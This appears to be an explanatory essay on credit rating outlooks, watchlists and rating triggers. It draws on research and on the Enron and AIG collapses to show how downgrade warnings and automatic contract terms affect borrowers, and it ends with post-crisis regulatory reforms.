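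S&P applies the same principle when it is sure that a rating should fall but unsure how far. It lowers the rating to the level that fits what it knows, then puts the new rating on CreditWatch. Suppose a fire destroys a company's main factory, and S&P concludes that the rating should fall by at least two notches, and perhaps four, depending on the company's insurance. S&P would make the two-notch cut immediately and keep the new rating on CreditWatch while it works out whether to cut further.

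A rating agency can also downgrade a borrower straight from a negative outlook. On 18 November 2025, the Dutch paint company AkzoNobel announced an agreement to combine with Axalta, which had a speculative-grade rating. Three days later, Moody's Ratings cut AkzoNobel from Baa2 to Baa3, the lowest investment grade, without first placing it on review. The outlook had been negative until then, so investors had some warning of the direction.

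### How often the warnings come true

S&P's 2009 criteria, republished in 2016, set a minimum probability for each signal. S&P could give a borrower a positive or negative outlook only if it saw at least a one-in-three chance that a trend or event would lead to a rating change within the outlook's horizon. CreditWatch required at least a one-in-two chance of a rating change within 90 days. S&P could also place a borrower on CreditWatch without estimating the odds if an event created enough uncertainty about the borrower to justify it.

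S&P's definitions of December 2025 omit these figures, but the agency still uses the one for CreditWatch. In November 2026, it put Chicago's BBB rating, two notches above speculative grade, on CreditWatch after the city's chief financial officer resigned during a budget dispute. According to Focal News' *S&P Puts Chicago on CreditWatch, Warning of Possible Downgrade Within 90 Days* (2026), the agency put the odds that it would lower the rating in that time at one in two or higher if the city's 2027 budget lacked structural fixes.

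Moody's publishes how often its warnings have been followed by downgrades, rather than a minimum likelihood. In its 2023 definitions, it reported that it had historically downgraded about a third of borrowers within 18 months of giving them a negative outlook. More than half of its reviews for downgrade had ended in a downgrade. About 90% of ratings stayed the same for a year after first receiving a stable outlook. If changes continued at the same pace, about 15% of those ratings would change within 18 months, including some upgrades. Borrowers given a negative outlook are therefore more than twice as likely to be downgraded within 18 months as those given a stable one, although most are not downgraded in that time.

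Moody's figures are similar to S&P's but measure something different. One in three is the lowest probability of a downgrade at which S&P would change an outlook, and many borrowers will have a higher probability, so a reader who treats this minimum as the average will underestimate the danger. If S&P's analysts judge these probabilities well, more than a third of negative outlooks should end in a downgrade.

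| Signal | Horizon or length | Likelihood of a change |
|---|---|---|
| S&P outlook | Up to two years for investment grade, one year for speculative grade | At least one in three, under the 2009 criteria |
| S&P CreditWatch | Normally up to 90 days | At least one in two; S&P still used this figure in November 2026 |
| Moody's outlook | Medium term; the next rating action comes on average within about a year | No minimum; about a third of negative outlooks led to a downgrade within 18 months |
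| Moody's review | Usually 30 to 90 days, longer if an event must come first | No minimum; more than half ended in the direction announced |
| Fitch Outlook | One to two years | No figure |
| Fitch Rating Watch | Relatively short; Fitch normally reports every six months | "Heightened", with no figure |

Many warnings end without a downgrade. In July 2025, Moody's Ratings kept the A1 rating of the French bank Société Générale and returned its outlook from negative to stable. The number of new warnings can jump from week to week. In one week of early 2026, S&P issued 13 negative outlooks and CreditWatch placements, up from three the week before, and downgraded eight borrowers. The warnings were concentrated in the BBB category, just above speculative grade, where a downgrade can have the most serious consequences.

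### Why grades lag behind the risk

Rating agencies say they rate "through the cycle", meaning that they try to judge how a borrower will fare over many years, including bad ones, and to ignore changes that will soon reverse. If a carmaker's profits collapsed in a recession and recovered two years later, a daily estimate of its risk would rise and then fall, but an agency that expected the recovery might not change its rating.

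Many investors like stable ratings. Someone pricing a loan today wants the latest estimate of the risk, but a fund allowed to hold only investment-grade debt may have to trade whenever a rating crosses that threshold. If the agency then reverses its decision, the fund pays to sell the debt and pays again to buy it back. Agencies therefore try to avoid reversals by waiting until they are confident that a change in risk will last, which means they re-rate the debt late when the change does last.

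Edward Altman and Herbert Rijken measured the sources of the stability of agencies' ratings in *How Rating Agencies Achieve Rating Stability* (2004). They built one statistical model that predicted agencies' ratings from financial ratios, and others that predicted default over different periods. The agencies' ratings resembled the long-term predictions of default more closely than the one-year ones, as rating through the cycle would suggest. This explained part of the stability, but a larger part came from the agencies' reluctance to change ratings. They tended to change a rating only once it was some distance from the one the model predicted, and then to close only part of the gap.

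Suppose that a rating agency acts only when a grade is two notches too high, and then lowers it by one. If a borrower's condition worsens by one notch, its grade stays the same. If it worsens by another, the agency downgrades it, but the grade is still one notch too high. The borrower then has to worsen by only one more notch to be downgraded again. Anyone who knew how the agency worked could see that a recently downgraded borrower was more likely than its peers to be downgraded again. Researchers call this pattern rating momentum.

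In a later study, published in 2006, Altman and Rijken estimated that this caution delays downgrades by roughly half a year, and upgrades by longer, compared with a rating that followed current risk. The agencies could react faster, but they would then have to reverse more decisions. An outlook or a watch partly avoids this problem, because an agency can report early doubts without changing the grade, and can withdraw them more easily than it could reverse a downgrade if they turn out to be wrong.

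### What the warnings add to the grade

If outlooks and watches capture the early doubts, they should account for much of the momentum in ratings. Jens Christensen, Ernst Hansen and David Lando studied this momentum without data on outlooks. In *Confidence sets for continuous time rating*, they assumed that each grade has a hidden "excited" state alongside its normal one. A borrower in the excited state has different odds of another rating change, and returns to the normal state after a random length of time. They estimated how long this return takes and the chances of moving to other grades from each state. They noted that with the right data, it would be natural to treat a negative outlook as the excited state.

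In *Rating Transition and Default Rates Conditioned on Outlooks* (2004), David Hamilton and Richard Cantor of Moody's used the agency's records of ratings, outlooks and reviews from the mid-1990s onwards. They grouped borrowers by current grade and by whether they had an outlook or were under review, then compared how often each group changed grade or defaulted. Most of the momentum disappeared within these groups, so a recent downgrade was much less useful for predicting another once investors knew the borrower's outlook. Borrowers with negative outlooks, and especially those under review for downgrade, also defaulted more often than others with the same grade.

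Hamilton and Cantor improved the ratings' predictions of default by lowering a rating one notch for a negative outlook and two for a review for downgrade. This result is hard to reconcile with Moody's official position that a committee giving a borrower a negative outlook also believes the current rating is right. If the rating fully reflected the borrower's risk on that day, lowering it for the outlook would not improve the prediction. An outlook therefore seems to include some information about present risk that the agency has left out of the rating to keep it stable.

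S&P Global Ratings sometimes uses one borrower's rating as an input when assessing another. If the input rating is on CreditWatch, S&P in some sectors replaces it with the next level up or down, according to its *Methodology for determining ratings based inputs* (2024). A warning can therefore affect other ratings before the agency has decided whether to change the original one.

The warnings do not fully make up for slow grades. In *The Added Value of Rating Outlooks and Rating Reviews to Corporate Bond Ratings* (2007), Altman and Rijken examined them from the viewpoint of an investor who cares about current risk and not about stable grades. Adding outlooks and reviews to the grades recovered only part of the information that such an investor loses because grades change slowly. A possible reason is that an agency that hesitates to reverse a downgrade also hesitates to issue a warning it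 will probably have to withdraw.

### Markets often move first

The prices of credit default swaps give investors another way to detect trouble. In a swap, one party pays a regular fee and the other promises compensation if a borrower defaults. The annual rate of this fee, called the spread, rises when traders think default is more likely. At a spread of 1%, protecting $10 million of debt costs $100,000 a year. Because traders can change the spread at any time, it may reveal a problem before a rating agency's committee has met.

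In a 2004 paper, *The Relationship Between Credit Default Swap Spreads, Bond Yields, and Credit Rating Announcements*, John Hull, Mirela Predescu and Alan White tested whether increases in swap spreads precede bad news from a rating agency. They matched a swap broker's quotes from 1998 to 2002 with Moody's announcements. The quarter of observations with the largest increases in spreads preceded about 43% of downgrades, 40% of reviews for downgrade and 51% of negative outlooks. If spreads had carried no useful information, each figure would have been about 25%. Traders anticipated many of the announcements, but most downgrades and reviews did not follow one of these large increases.

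Hull and his colleagues also found that spreads rose significantly around announcements of reviews for downgrade, but not around downgrades or negative outlooks. In *Informational Efficiency of Credit Default Swap and Stock Markets* (2004), Lars Norden and Martin Weber studied announcements by all three large agencies from 2000 to 2002, adjusting for general market movements. Share prices and swap spreads began to react two to three months before the agencies announced downgrades and reviews for downgrade. Reviews for downgrade by S&P and Moody's moved the markets more than any other announcements.

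A possible downgrade can move prices more than an actual one because, once a review has begun, investors think a downgrade is more likely than not, and much of the loss is already in the price when the decision comes. If a downgrade would cut a bond's value by 4%, and investors think that the review makes it 50% likely, the price should fall by about 2% at the start of the review, then fall by another 2% if the downgrade comes or recover if it doesn't. The warning splits one large shock into two smaller ones, but it may not reduce the total, and these studies do not show that it does. They also cover only a few years around the corporate scandals of 2001 and 2002, when the swap market was young.

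### A watch as an implicit contract

If markets already know much of what the agencies announce, a watch needs another use to be worth having. Arnoud Boot, Todd Milbourn and Anjolein Schmeits proposed one in *Credit Ratings as Coordination Mechanisms* (2006). They argued that a company's prospects depend partly on what its lenders expect, and that a rating can help everyone settle on the better of two possible outcomes.

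In a simplified example with invented numbers, a company has to borrow $100 million, and its owners can choose between two plans. The cautious plan has a 90% chance of producing $180 million, and the risky plan has a 60% chance of producing $200 million. If either plan fails, it produces nothing. Lenders ask for a repayment just large enough to get back $100 million on average.

If lenders expect caution, they ask for a repayment of about $111 million. The owners would then make an average of $62 million from the cautious plan and $53 million from the gamble, so they choose caution. If lenders expect the gamble, they ask for about $167 million, because they will be repaid only 60% of the time. The owners would then average only $12 million from caution but $20 million from the gamble, so they gamble. Lenders' expectations are therefore self-fulfilling, even though the cautious plan is worth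 far more in total.

No single lender can fix this by trusting the company, because the company's borrowing terms depend on what other lenders do. A public rating gives lenders something to agree on. If enough of them offer good terms to companies with a certain grade, perhaps because their own rules refer to ratings, a company with that grade can borrow cheaply enough to make caution worthwhile, and its caution then justifies the rating.

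A watch extends this arrangement to a company whose condition has worsened. The agency announces that it may lower the rating, and the company can then take costly steps to keep it, such as selling a subsidiary, raising money from shareholders or abandoning a risky project. Before confirming or lowering the rating, the agency can use confidential information to check whether the company has done enough. Boot and his colleagues call this an implicit contract. The company and the agency sign nothing, but both know what is expected, and the prospect of paying more for loans gives the company a reason to comply.

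A watch can prompt a company to improve only if the company can repair the damage in the time available, the agency can tell real improvement from promises, and enough investors would react to the final decision. If investors would not charge the company more after a downgrade, the threat of one would give it no reason to improve. If the company's condition were already beyond repair, a watch would only delay an accurate rating.

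Rating agencies sometimes say fairly explicitly what would prevent a downgrade. In September 2012, Moody's had a negative outlook on the United States, which then had its highest rating, Aaa. The agency said it would return the outlook to stable if budget talks in 2013 led to policies that stabilised the country's debt. Otherwise it expected to lower the rating, probably by one notch (SAnews, *Moody's warns of US rating downgrade*, 2012).

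Moody's also discouraged stabilising the debt too abruptly. If Congress had done so through the "fiscal cliff", a set of large tax increases and spending cuts due to take effect at once, Moody's would have wanted evidence that the economy could recover from the shock before it considered a stable outlook. Moody's restored the stable outlook in July 2013 without a downgrade. The warning may have had little to do with this, since Congress had many other reasons to act, but Moody's had told the government what would help and that the fiscal cliff would not bring immediate relief.

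S&P attached a similar condition to its 2026 warning to Chicago, linking the risk of a downgrade to the quality of the city's next budget. Pope (2026), in *Chicago faces possible credit downgrade amid budget turmoil*, reported that the watch itself raised the possibility of higher borrowing costs. A small increase during the watch may give the city more reason to repair its finances, but a large one would make the repair harder to afford.

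### Evidence for the contract

In *The Economic Function of Credit Rating Agencies* (2010), Christina Bannier and Christian Hirsch looked for signs of such contracts using Moody's ratings from 1982 to 2004. Moody's made its watchlist a formal part of the rating process in 1991, so Bannier and Hirsch could compare rating decisions and market reactions before and after the change.

The watchlist seemed to serve different purposes for strong and weak borrowers. For strong ones, Bannier and Hirsch concluded that Moody's used it mainly to give investors better information. For weak ones, the pattern fitted an implicit contract, in which the threat of a downgrade kept the borrower from taking on more risk. This is plausible because a weak company has more to gain from a gamble and more to lose if lenders turn away. But bond markets changed in many other ways over those two decades, so the comparison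 cannot fully isolate the watchlist's effect. The study supports the theory but does not prove that the watchlist led any particular company to improve its finances.

The theory also makes the agencies' track records harder to interpret. If a company on watch sells assets, pays down its debt and keeps its rating, the warning counts as a false alarm, even though it was a success for the company and its lenders. A company that would have recovered anyway leaves the same record. The share of warnings that end in a downgrade is therefore some evidence of how well an agency predicts, but it cannot by itself show how much good the warnings do.

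### What a watch does that a price cannot

Even if prices move first, they move for many reasons, and most large increases in swap spreads do not lead to a review. Suppose that 20 out of 1,000 companies go under review for downgrade in some period. If the figure from Hull and his colleagues holds, the 250 companies with the largest increases in spreads will include about eight of them. An investor who treated all 250 increases as warnings would have about 242 false alarms and miss about 12 reviews. By comparison, more than half of Moody's reviews for downgrade have led to a downgrade.

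Managers also can't tell from a falling price what they would have to do to reassure lenders, or when anyone will judge whether they have done it. Each lender can see the fall but has to guess how the others will respond. When an agency places a company on watch, all the lenders get the same information at the same time. The agency usually names the problem and sets a rough date for a decision, so a lender has some reason to expect that others will wait for the result. A watch can therefore be valuable even if it contains no facts new to traders.

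This power to coordinate can also do harm. If lenders treat a watch as a reason to leave immediately, each has to worry about being the last to leave. In the earlier example, they would demand $167 million during the review, which would give the owners a reason to gamble before the agency had finished. The downgrade would then be justified, even though the company might have kept its rating if its lenders had waited.

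## What happens when a downgrade forces action

When a borrower's rating falls, its lenders are often free to wait, but they have less freedom if a rating trigger applies. A rating trigger is a contract term or rule that requires action when a rating falls below a stated grade, whatever the people involved think of the borrower's prospects. Many triggers do little more than raise an interest rate. Harsher ones can force a struggling company to find a large sum of cash within days, leaving it weaker than when the agency downgraded it.

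### How a trigger works

Suppose a manufacturer owes its banks $300 million and plans to repay them out of five years' profits. The loan agreement lets the banks demand early repayment if the company's rating drops below investment grade. An agency then lowers the rating below that level because it thinks the risk of default has risen from 2% to 4%. If the banks demand repayment, the company needs $300 million at once. Other lenders know about the downgrade, so they charge more or refuse to lend, and buyers who know the company is desperate offer little for its factories. If it can't raise the money, it defaults, even though the agency thought default was unlikely.

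Other triggers require collateral, which is cash or safe securities that a company hands over to guarantee what it may owe later. These terms are common in derivatives contracts, where the amount one side owes the other changes with market prices. The company may get the collateral back, but until then it can't use it to pay wages or other lenders.

One trigger can also set off another. CFO, a magazine for finance executives, described how a downgrade of the Californian utility PG&E allowed banks to stop funding its short-term debt. PG&E then failed to pay that debt, which put it in default on other debts.

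Rules that restrict investors' holdings of speculative-grade bonds affect the borrower less directly. American insurers, for example, have to hold more capital against these bonds. Investment-grade indexes also drop a bond that is downgraded to speculative grade, so funds that track them sell it. Widespread selling lowers the price of the borrower's bonds and makes its next loan more expensive, though nobody demands cash from it. Such rules were widespread before the financial crisis. The SEC (2007), which regulates American securities markets, explained that federal and state laws used recognised agencies' ratings to grant benefits and set requirements.

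### Enron's last seven weeks

Enron, a Houston energy trader, went bankrupt less than seven weeks after rating agencies began to review its debt. In mid-October 2001 it reported a quarterly loss of $618 million and a $1.2 billion reduction in shareholders' equity, as Pellecchia (2002), of Fitch, later told a Senate committee. On 16 October, Moody's (2001) placed about $13 billion of Enron's debt on review for downgrade. Fitch put Enron on Rating Watch on 25 October, warning that the company would struggle to raise money and do business if investors and trading partners kept losing confidence.

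According to a U.S. Senate committee's record, Moody's lowered Enron to Baa2 on 29 October, S&P cut its rating on 1 November, and Fitch cut it to BBB−, the lowest investment grade, on 5 November. S&P soon lowered its rating to the same level. On 19 November, Enron disclosed in a regulatory filing that a downgrade a week earlier could force it to repay $690 million by the following week. A further cut could bring forward another $3.9 billion in debt tied to its partnerships. The company did not expect to remain a going concern if that happened, according to Fox News' *Enron Hits Decade Low After Debt Warning*.

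The further cut came nine days later, on 28 November. *Energy Giant Enron on Verge of Bankruptcy* (PBS, 2001) reported that Enron had to repay $3.9 billion immediately, while *Enron downgraded to junk bond status; bankruptcy a risk* (de Rouffignac, 2001) put the sum at $3.3 billion. Dynegy, a smaller rival, withdrew its $9 billion all-share offer for Enron the same day. Enron's shares, which had peaked at $85, fell to 61 cents, and the company filed for bankruptcy on 2 December.

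The triggers meant that a single decision by the agencies could set off billions of dollars of demands on Enron. They did not cause its losses, and the company might well have failed without them. Enron had six weeks' notice from the first review, but during that time it also lost the confidence of the lenders it would have needed to borrow from.

### A survey of triggers

In December 2001, Moody's asked nearly 1,900 American companies to list every rating trigger in their contracts. Moody's (2002) analysed the replies of 771 companies rated Ba1, the highest speculative grade, or better. Of these, 675 (87.5%) had at least one trigger. Together they reported 2,819 triggers with 3,681 possible consequences, and Moody's thought the true number was higher because some companies wrote only that a term occurred several times.

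Investors could have found only 22.5% of these triggers in the companies' regulatory filings. About half of the disclosed triggers merely adjusted an interest rate. Triggers that required collateral or ended a contract were among the least likely to be disclosed.

| Consequence of a downgrade | Share of all consequences | Share of these that companies disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Company must post collateral or a guarantee | 21.6% | 6.2% |
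| Interest rate changes | 21.1% | 42.4% |
| Derivatives contract ends | 8.5% | 5.1% |
| Company is in default | 5.3% | 20.1% |
| Bank loan falls due early | 4.0% | 19.6% |
| Bondholders can demand repayment | 3.0% | 45.5% |

Some companies learned of their own triggers only when they searched their files for the survey. Others had conflicting terms. Northern Border Partners, a pipeline company, had promised to offer to buy back $475 million of notes if it lost its investment-grade rating, but making that offer would have put it in default on its bank loan. It decided that renegotiating the loan to remove the conflict would cost too much. Moody's also surveyed 345 companies in Europe, where The Global Treasurer's *Rating Triggers Widely Used In Europe But Overall Awareness Is Limited* (2002) reported that triggers were common among borrowers in the low to middle investment grades.

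A rating agency therefore could not tell from public documents how much damage a downgrade would do. The issuer of an AI warning would have the same problem if private contracts referred to the warning.

### AIG's collateral calls

American International Group (AIG), a giant insurer, nearly collapsed in September 2008 because of commitments made outside its regulated insurance business. Its subsidiary AIG Financial Products had sold credit default swaps on mortgage-related securities. The buyers could demand collateral as those securities lost value, and more collateral if AIG's own credit rating fell.

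AIG had disclosed this danger in its August filing, reproduced in ThinkAdvisor's *What AIG Said About Ratings In Its Last 10-Q* (2008). The company explained that a downgrade could force the subsidiary to post collateral, repay its positions or find a stronger guarantor. According to a Fitch report described in *AIG secures £20 billion bridge loan, but still downgraded*, AIG estimated that, as of the end of July, a one-notch cut by one of the other two big agencies could require it to post $10.5 billion in collateral, and a one-notch cut by both could require $13.3 billion.

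The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's *September 2008* describes what followed. During August, S&P and Moody's warned that they would downgrade AIG unless it dealt with its problems. An analyst at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York listed the rating triggers among his concerns. On Friday 12 September, both agencies warned again. AIG had about nine billion dollars in cash, which its executives did not expect to last through the next week. The group owned far more than that, but insurance regulators restricted the cash its subsidiaries could pass to the parent company.

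On 15 September, hours after the investment bank Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy, all three agencies downgraded AIG. S&P cut its rating three notches, from AA− to A−, while Moody's cut it two, from Aa3 to A2, as did Fitch. The swap buyers demanded billions more in collateral, and AIG could no longer sell short-term debt. A group of banks that might have lent it money decided to protect their own finances instead. The next day, the Federal Reserve offered an $85 billion loan. GAO, the audit office of Congress, later counted $182.3 billion of federal aid authorised for AIG.

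All of the new ratings were still well within investment grade, so the cliff effect can also occur above the line between BBB− and BB+. Smaller downgrades would not have helped much. After the actual cuts, trading partners could demand $14.5 billion, according to the August filing cited in Trade Arabia's *AIG tumbles, worsening financial carnage*. By AIG's own figures, a one-notch downgrade would have been enough to trigger about $13.3 billion of that.

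The triggers were only part of AIG's trouble. *AIG in Hindsight* (McDonald and Paulson, 2015) found that the company also lost at least $21 billion on its securities lending business, in which it lent out securities and invested the cash it received in return, much of it in mortgage-related assets. Borrowers were already asking for their cash back before the downgrades. AIG had several weeks of explicit warnings, but it had too little cash, and nobody was willing to supply enough in time.

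### Separating the rule from the bad news

Enron and AIG were both in deep trouble before their rating triggers took effect, so their histories can't show how much harm the triggers added. To measure that harm, researchers need to compare downgrades that give similar news about a firm but impose different obligations on it.

*Regulatory pressure and fire sales in the corporate bond market* (Ellul, Jotikasthira and Lundblad, 2011) makes such a comparison among American insurers. Insurers held more than a third of investment-grade corporate bonds and had to hold extra capital for any that fell to speculative grade. If many sold at once, other insurers could not easily buy, because the same rules applied to them. Ellul and colleagues expected these sales to push the price below what the bond was worth, and the price to recover as other buyers arrived. If the downgrade mattered only as news,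 the price should fall and stay down.

A 2009 draft of the study by Ellul and colleagues followed 1,179 bonds that agencies downgraded to speculative grade between 2001 and 2005. It adjusted their prices for general movements in interest rates, credit markets and shares. From two weeks before the downgrade to four weeks after it, the median price was about 10% below its level 20 weeks before the downgrade. By 20 weeks after the downgrade, the loss had shrunk to about 2%, with most of the recovery complete by week 16. An insurer that sold at the bottom received about $90 for a bond that would have been worth about $98 four months later.

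The control group was bonds that agencies had downgraded to BBB−, just above the line. There was bad news about these bonds too, but their owners did not face the same extra capital charge. The bonds' prices fell by about 3.5% to 4% and did not recover. The researchers also compared the fallen bonds by owner. In the first five weeks, bonds held mainly by insurers with little spare capital lost more than 14%, while those held by better-capitalised insurers lost less than 8%. News about the borrowers does not easily explain this difference.

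Advance notice didn't stop insurers' net selling from peaking in the week of the downgrade. Many of the bonds had been on watch for months, and about 96% had been within two notches of speculative grade. Insurers had already been net sellers for about 20 weeks. A watch can persuade some holders to sell early, but the rule still gives the rest a reason to sell on the same day.

The draft acknowledges that nobody can observe a bond's true value directly, so it infers that value from where the price settled. Ambrose, Cai and Helwege, who used the same kind of forced trade to separate selling pressure from news, had found that insurers sold only a fairly small part of their holdings. According to a later abstract of *Regulatory Pressure and Fire Sales in the Corporate Bond Market*, many downgraded bonds showed no strong price response. The published article confines its claim to bonds whose owners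 were especially likely to have to sell, and reports larger effects when the insurance industry was in distress and other buyers were short of capital.

Another way to isolate a rule's effect is to change a rating's legal force without changing the rating, as happened in February 2003, when the SEC certified the Canadian agency Dominion Bond Rating Service for use in regulations on bond investment. Dominion had already published its ratings, so investors learned nothing new about the borrowers from the certification. *Do Regulations Based on Credit Ratings Affect a Firm's Cost of Capital?* (Kisgen and Strahan, 2010) found that borrowing costs still moved in the direction that Dominion's ratings implied. A rating one notch higher from Dominion reduced a company's cost of debt by 0.39 percentage points, or about $2 million a year on $500 million of bonds. The effect came from companies that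 Dominion rated more favourably than the other agencies did, which makes sense if the better rating satisfied a rule that had kept some investors out.

Private rules can have similar effects. *Feedback Effects of Credit Ratings* (Manso, 2011) cites a study of a 2005 change in how Lehman Brothers' indexes classified bonds on which the rating agencies disagreed. The change moved some bonds from the speculative-grade index to the investment-grade one without any agency upgrading them, and their prices rose.

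More recent studies of "fallen angels", bonds that have dropped out of investment grade, have found smaller effects. The European Central Bank's *Understanding what happens when "angels fall"* (November 2020) reported that these bonds had generally not become abnormally hard to trade after a downgrade, with some notable exceptions early in the pandemic. *When bond ratings slip, investors shrug* (Langton, 2021) reported that a Moody's study of nearly 700 fallen companies from 2000 to 2020 found that prices had reacted less to downgrades since 2010 than in the early 2000s.

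Investors may now anticipate downgrades better, or fewer of them may have to sell. But an average over many separate downgrades is a poor guide to a crisis in which hundreds of borrowers are downgraded at once, as the European Central Bank warned about its own results. Mutual funds often buy what insurers have to sell, but they became less willing to do so after regulations changed following the 2008 crisis.

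### When either grade would be accurate

When a rating affects a borrower's costs, it also affects the borrower's risk, so an agency cannot assess that risk independently of the grade. Manso (2013) modeled this feedback. A simplified example with invented numbers shows the main idea.

An agency gives a company grade A if its risk of default is below 10%, and grade B otherwise. With grade A, the company pays low interest and its risk of default is 6%. With grade B, it pays high interest, which uses up cash it needs elsewhere, and its risk is 18%. Whichever grade the agency chooses will therefore be correct, so an agency that cares only about accuracy has no reason to prefer either.

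Suppose a mild recession adds five percentage points to the risk at each grade. At grade A the risk is 11%, which is too high for an A, so the agency downgrades the company. Its interest rate then rises, which raises the risk to 23%. The recession accounts for five points of the 17-point increase, and the downgrade for the other 12. If the company's interest rate had been fixed, its risk would have been 11% whatever its grade.

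| | Risk at grade A | Risk at grade B | Accurate grades | Grade the company has |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the recession | 6% | 18% | A or B | A |
| During the recession | 11% | 23% | B only | B |
| After the recession | 6% | 18% | A or B | Still B |

The company doesn't automatically regain its grade when the recession ends. It is still paying high interest and has an 18% risk of default, so an agency that reviews it at that point confirms the B. To earn an upgrade while paying the higher rate, the company would have to improve by more than eight points beyond its original condition.

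In the full model, a company's cash flow rises and falls at random, and its owners stop paying its debts once cash flow drops to some level *d*. The agency sets a minimum cash flow *h* for each better grade, so that its grades match the risk of default over a given period. If the agency raises *h*, the company pays high interest over a wider range of cash flows, so its owners stop paying sooner and *d* rises. A higher *d* makes the company riskier at any given cash flow, so the agency has to raise *h* to keep its grades accurate. An equilibrium is a pair of values at which neither side wants to change its own. Because each value rises with the other, there can be several equilibria.

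Manso calls the most lenient of these the "soft" equilibrium and the harshest the "tough" one. The grades are accurate in both, but companies default less often in the soft one, so total welfare is higher. In one of his numerical examples, expected losses from bankruptcy are close to zero in the soft equilibrium and about 10% of the company's value in the tough one. A small shock can eliminate the soft equilibrium, causing a downgrade of several notches or an immediate default.

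Triggers don't always create this danger. Manso also proves that, under one standard assumption about how cash flow changes, there is only one equilibrium even if interest depends on the rating. Small shocks then change the rating only gradually. Whether a company is near a cliff depends on its finances and on how steeply its costs rise.

### What an agency should do about a trigger

Two companies with the same finances but different triggers do not have the same risk of default, so an agency that ignores the triggers will misjudge one of them. S&P at first saw little point in lowering a company's rating because of its triggers, writing in December 2001, "To lower a rating because we might lower it makes little sense" (quoted by Manso). It revised its view in 2004.

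After its 2002 survey, Moody's announced that it would run stress tests to check whether companies with dangerous triggers could survive if lenders demanded early repayment and banks withdrew their credit lines. It also said it would not hold back a downgrade to spare a company the consequences. This gives companies a good reason to arrange spare cash or remove the triggers. Manso objects that failing the test does not prove that a company deserves a lower grade. The company may fail only if the agency downgrades it, so downgrading it for failing the test would create the conditions in which it fails.

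He suggests that agencies should care about the borrower's survival as well as accuracy, and that small fees from borrowers could give them a reason to. A borrower that goes bankrupt stops paying fees, so an agency choosing between two accurate grades would choose the one that lets the borrower survive. But an agency with this incentive may also choose a lenient grade that isn't accurate.

In *Who Prices Credit Rating Inflation?*, Herpfer and Maturana (2025) found that rating agencies were slower and less likely to downgrade companies when a downgrade would raise the interest on the companies' loans. The agencies were more lenient towards their most profitable clients, which suggests that they were not simply trying to avoid needless bankruptcies. The lending banks seemed to understand the problem, since they charged for it and sold more of the affected loans to other investors, who allowed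 for it less.

Severe automatic consequences can make a warning less reliable as well as more disruptive. The risk is greater for AI companies because they mostly assess themselves.

Having several agencies would not necessarily help. When they disagree, a contract has to specify which rating counts. Manso cites a check of 50 loan contracts, of which 22 used the highest rating, 20 the lowest and eight an average. In his model, using the highest rating leads to the soft equilibrium. Using the lowest leads to the tough one, because any one agency can make the company riskier by downgrading it, and the others then have to follow to stay accurate.

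A laboratory experiment supports the idea that credit ratings influence investors partly through their expectations of one another. In *Credit Ratings and Investments* (Bayona, Peia and Vlahu, 2023), participants decided whether to invest in companies whose success depended on how many others invested. Ratings strongly affected their choices, mainly by changing what they believed other investors would do and much less by changing their view of the company.

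### The case for triggers

Lenders have good reasons to ask for triggers. After receiving a loan, a borrower can take on more debt or start a riskier business, and a lender at a fixed rate then bears part of the added risk without earning more. If the rate rises after a downgrade, the borrower bears more of that cost, which discourages it from taking the risk. The threat of a downgrade can keep a company cautious, as in the implicit contract between a company and an agency that Boot and his colleagues described. A trigger makes the threat more credible because nobody has to decide to carry it out. It can also save a small lender the expense of monitoring the borrower, and lenders with this protection may accept a lower interest rate while the borrower's rating is good.

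Triggers can protect people who never chose to lend. The Moody's survey found that some companies had to guarantee the cost of cleaning up waste or closing a mine if they lost their investment-grade rating. Without such a rule, the public might have to pay for this work if the company went bankrupt. Some small airlines had agreed to let their card payment processors hold back more cash as the airlines' ratings fell, to cover refunds for cancelled flights.

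But a protection that works for one lender can fail when every lender has it. Suppose a company owes ten lenders $100 million each and has $300 million in cash. If only one lender has a trigger, the company can repay it in full and carry on. If all ten have one and demand their $1 billion, the company goes bankrupt. If a hurried sale of its assets brings its cash to $600 million, each lender gets $60 million. If they had all waited, and the company had an 85% chance of repaying in full and a 15% chance of the same bankruptcy, each would have received $94 million on average. Pamela Stumpp, who led the Moody's survey, called the result "mutual assured destruction" in an interview with CFO.

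Every lender might therefore prefer that no contract contained harsh triggers, yet each has a reason to want one in its own. After Enron's failure, some companies began trying to remove the most troublesome terms, according to Treasury & Risk's *Trigger Unhappy* (2002). Moody's noted that the energy companies Dynegy, El Paso and Williams were refinancing debt to do so.

Milder triggers keep some of the benefits. The survey described derivatives contracts that raised the price after one downgrade, required collateral after a second and ended only after a third. These steps give the borrower time to react, but they can still come too quickly if its rating falls several notches in a day, as AIG's did.

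### Reducing mechanical reliance on ratings

After the financial crisis, US lawmakers tried to stop credit ratings from triggering compulsory action. Section 939A of the Dodd-Frank Act, passed in July 2010, gave federal agencies a year to review their rules for references to credit ratings. They then had to replace those references with whatever standard of creditworthiness they considered appropriate.

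In October 2010, the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators from the world's largest economies, published its *Principles for Reducing Reliance on CRA Ratings*. The board wanted authorities to remove ratings from laws and standards wherever they had a suitable alternative, and investors to build up their own ability to judge credit risk. Banks and funds could still consult ratings, but not as a substitute for their own assessment. To address the problem that AIG had faced, one principle advised against derivatives contracts in which a change of rating automatically triggered a large, sudden demand for collateral.

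American bank regulators kept the term "investment grade", but their 2012 rules let banks decide which securities qualify. A bank can treat a security as investment grade if it judges that the issuer is unlikely to default and will repay in full and on time. It can use a rating as part of the evidence. Since banks can reach different conclusions at different times, they are less likely to sell all at once. But a bank that would rather not sell can judge a security too favourably, and its supervisor has to notice.

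Regulators largely stopped distinguishing between corporate borrowers when setting bank capital requirements. Under the standard American approach adopted in 2013, a bank holds the same capital against a company's debt whether its rating is AAA or BB. A downgrade therefore doesn't cause a sudden jump in required capital, but a bank also needs no extra capital when it lends to a riskier company.

Section 939A did not apply to private contracts or to the states, which regulate insurance. State regulators still use ratings to set the capital that insurers must hold against most corporate bonds. Since 2021, however, they have divided life insurers' bonds into many more classes, so the requirement rises in smaller steps as ratings fall.

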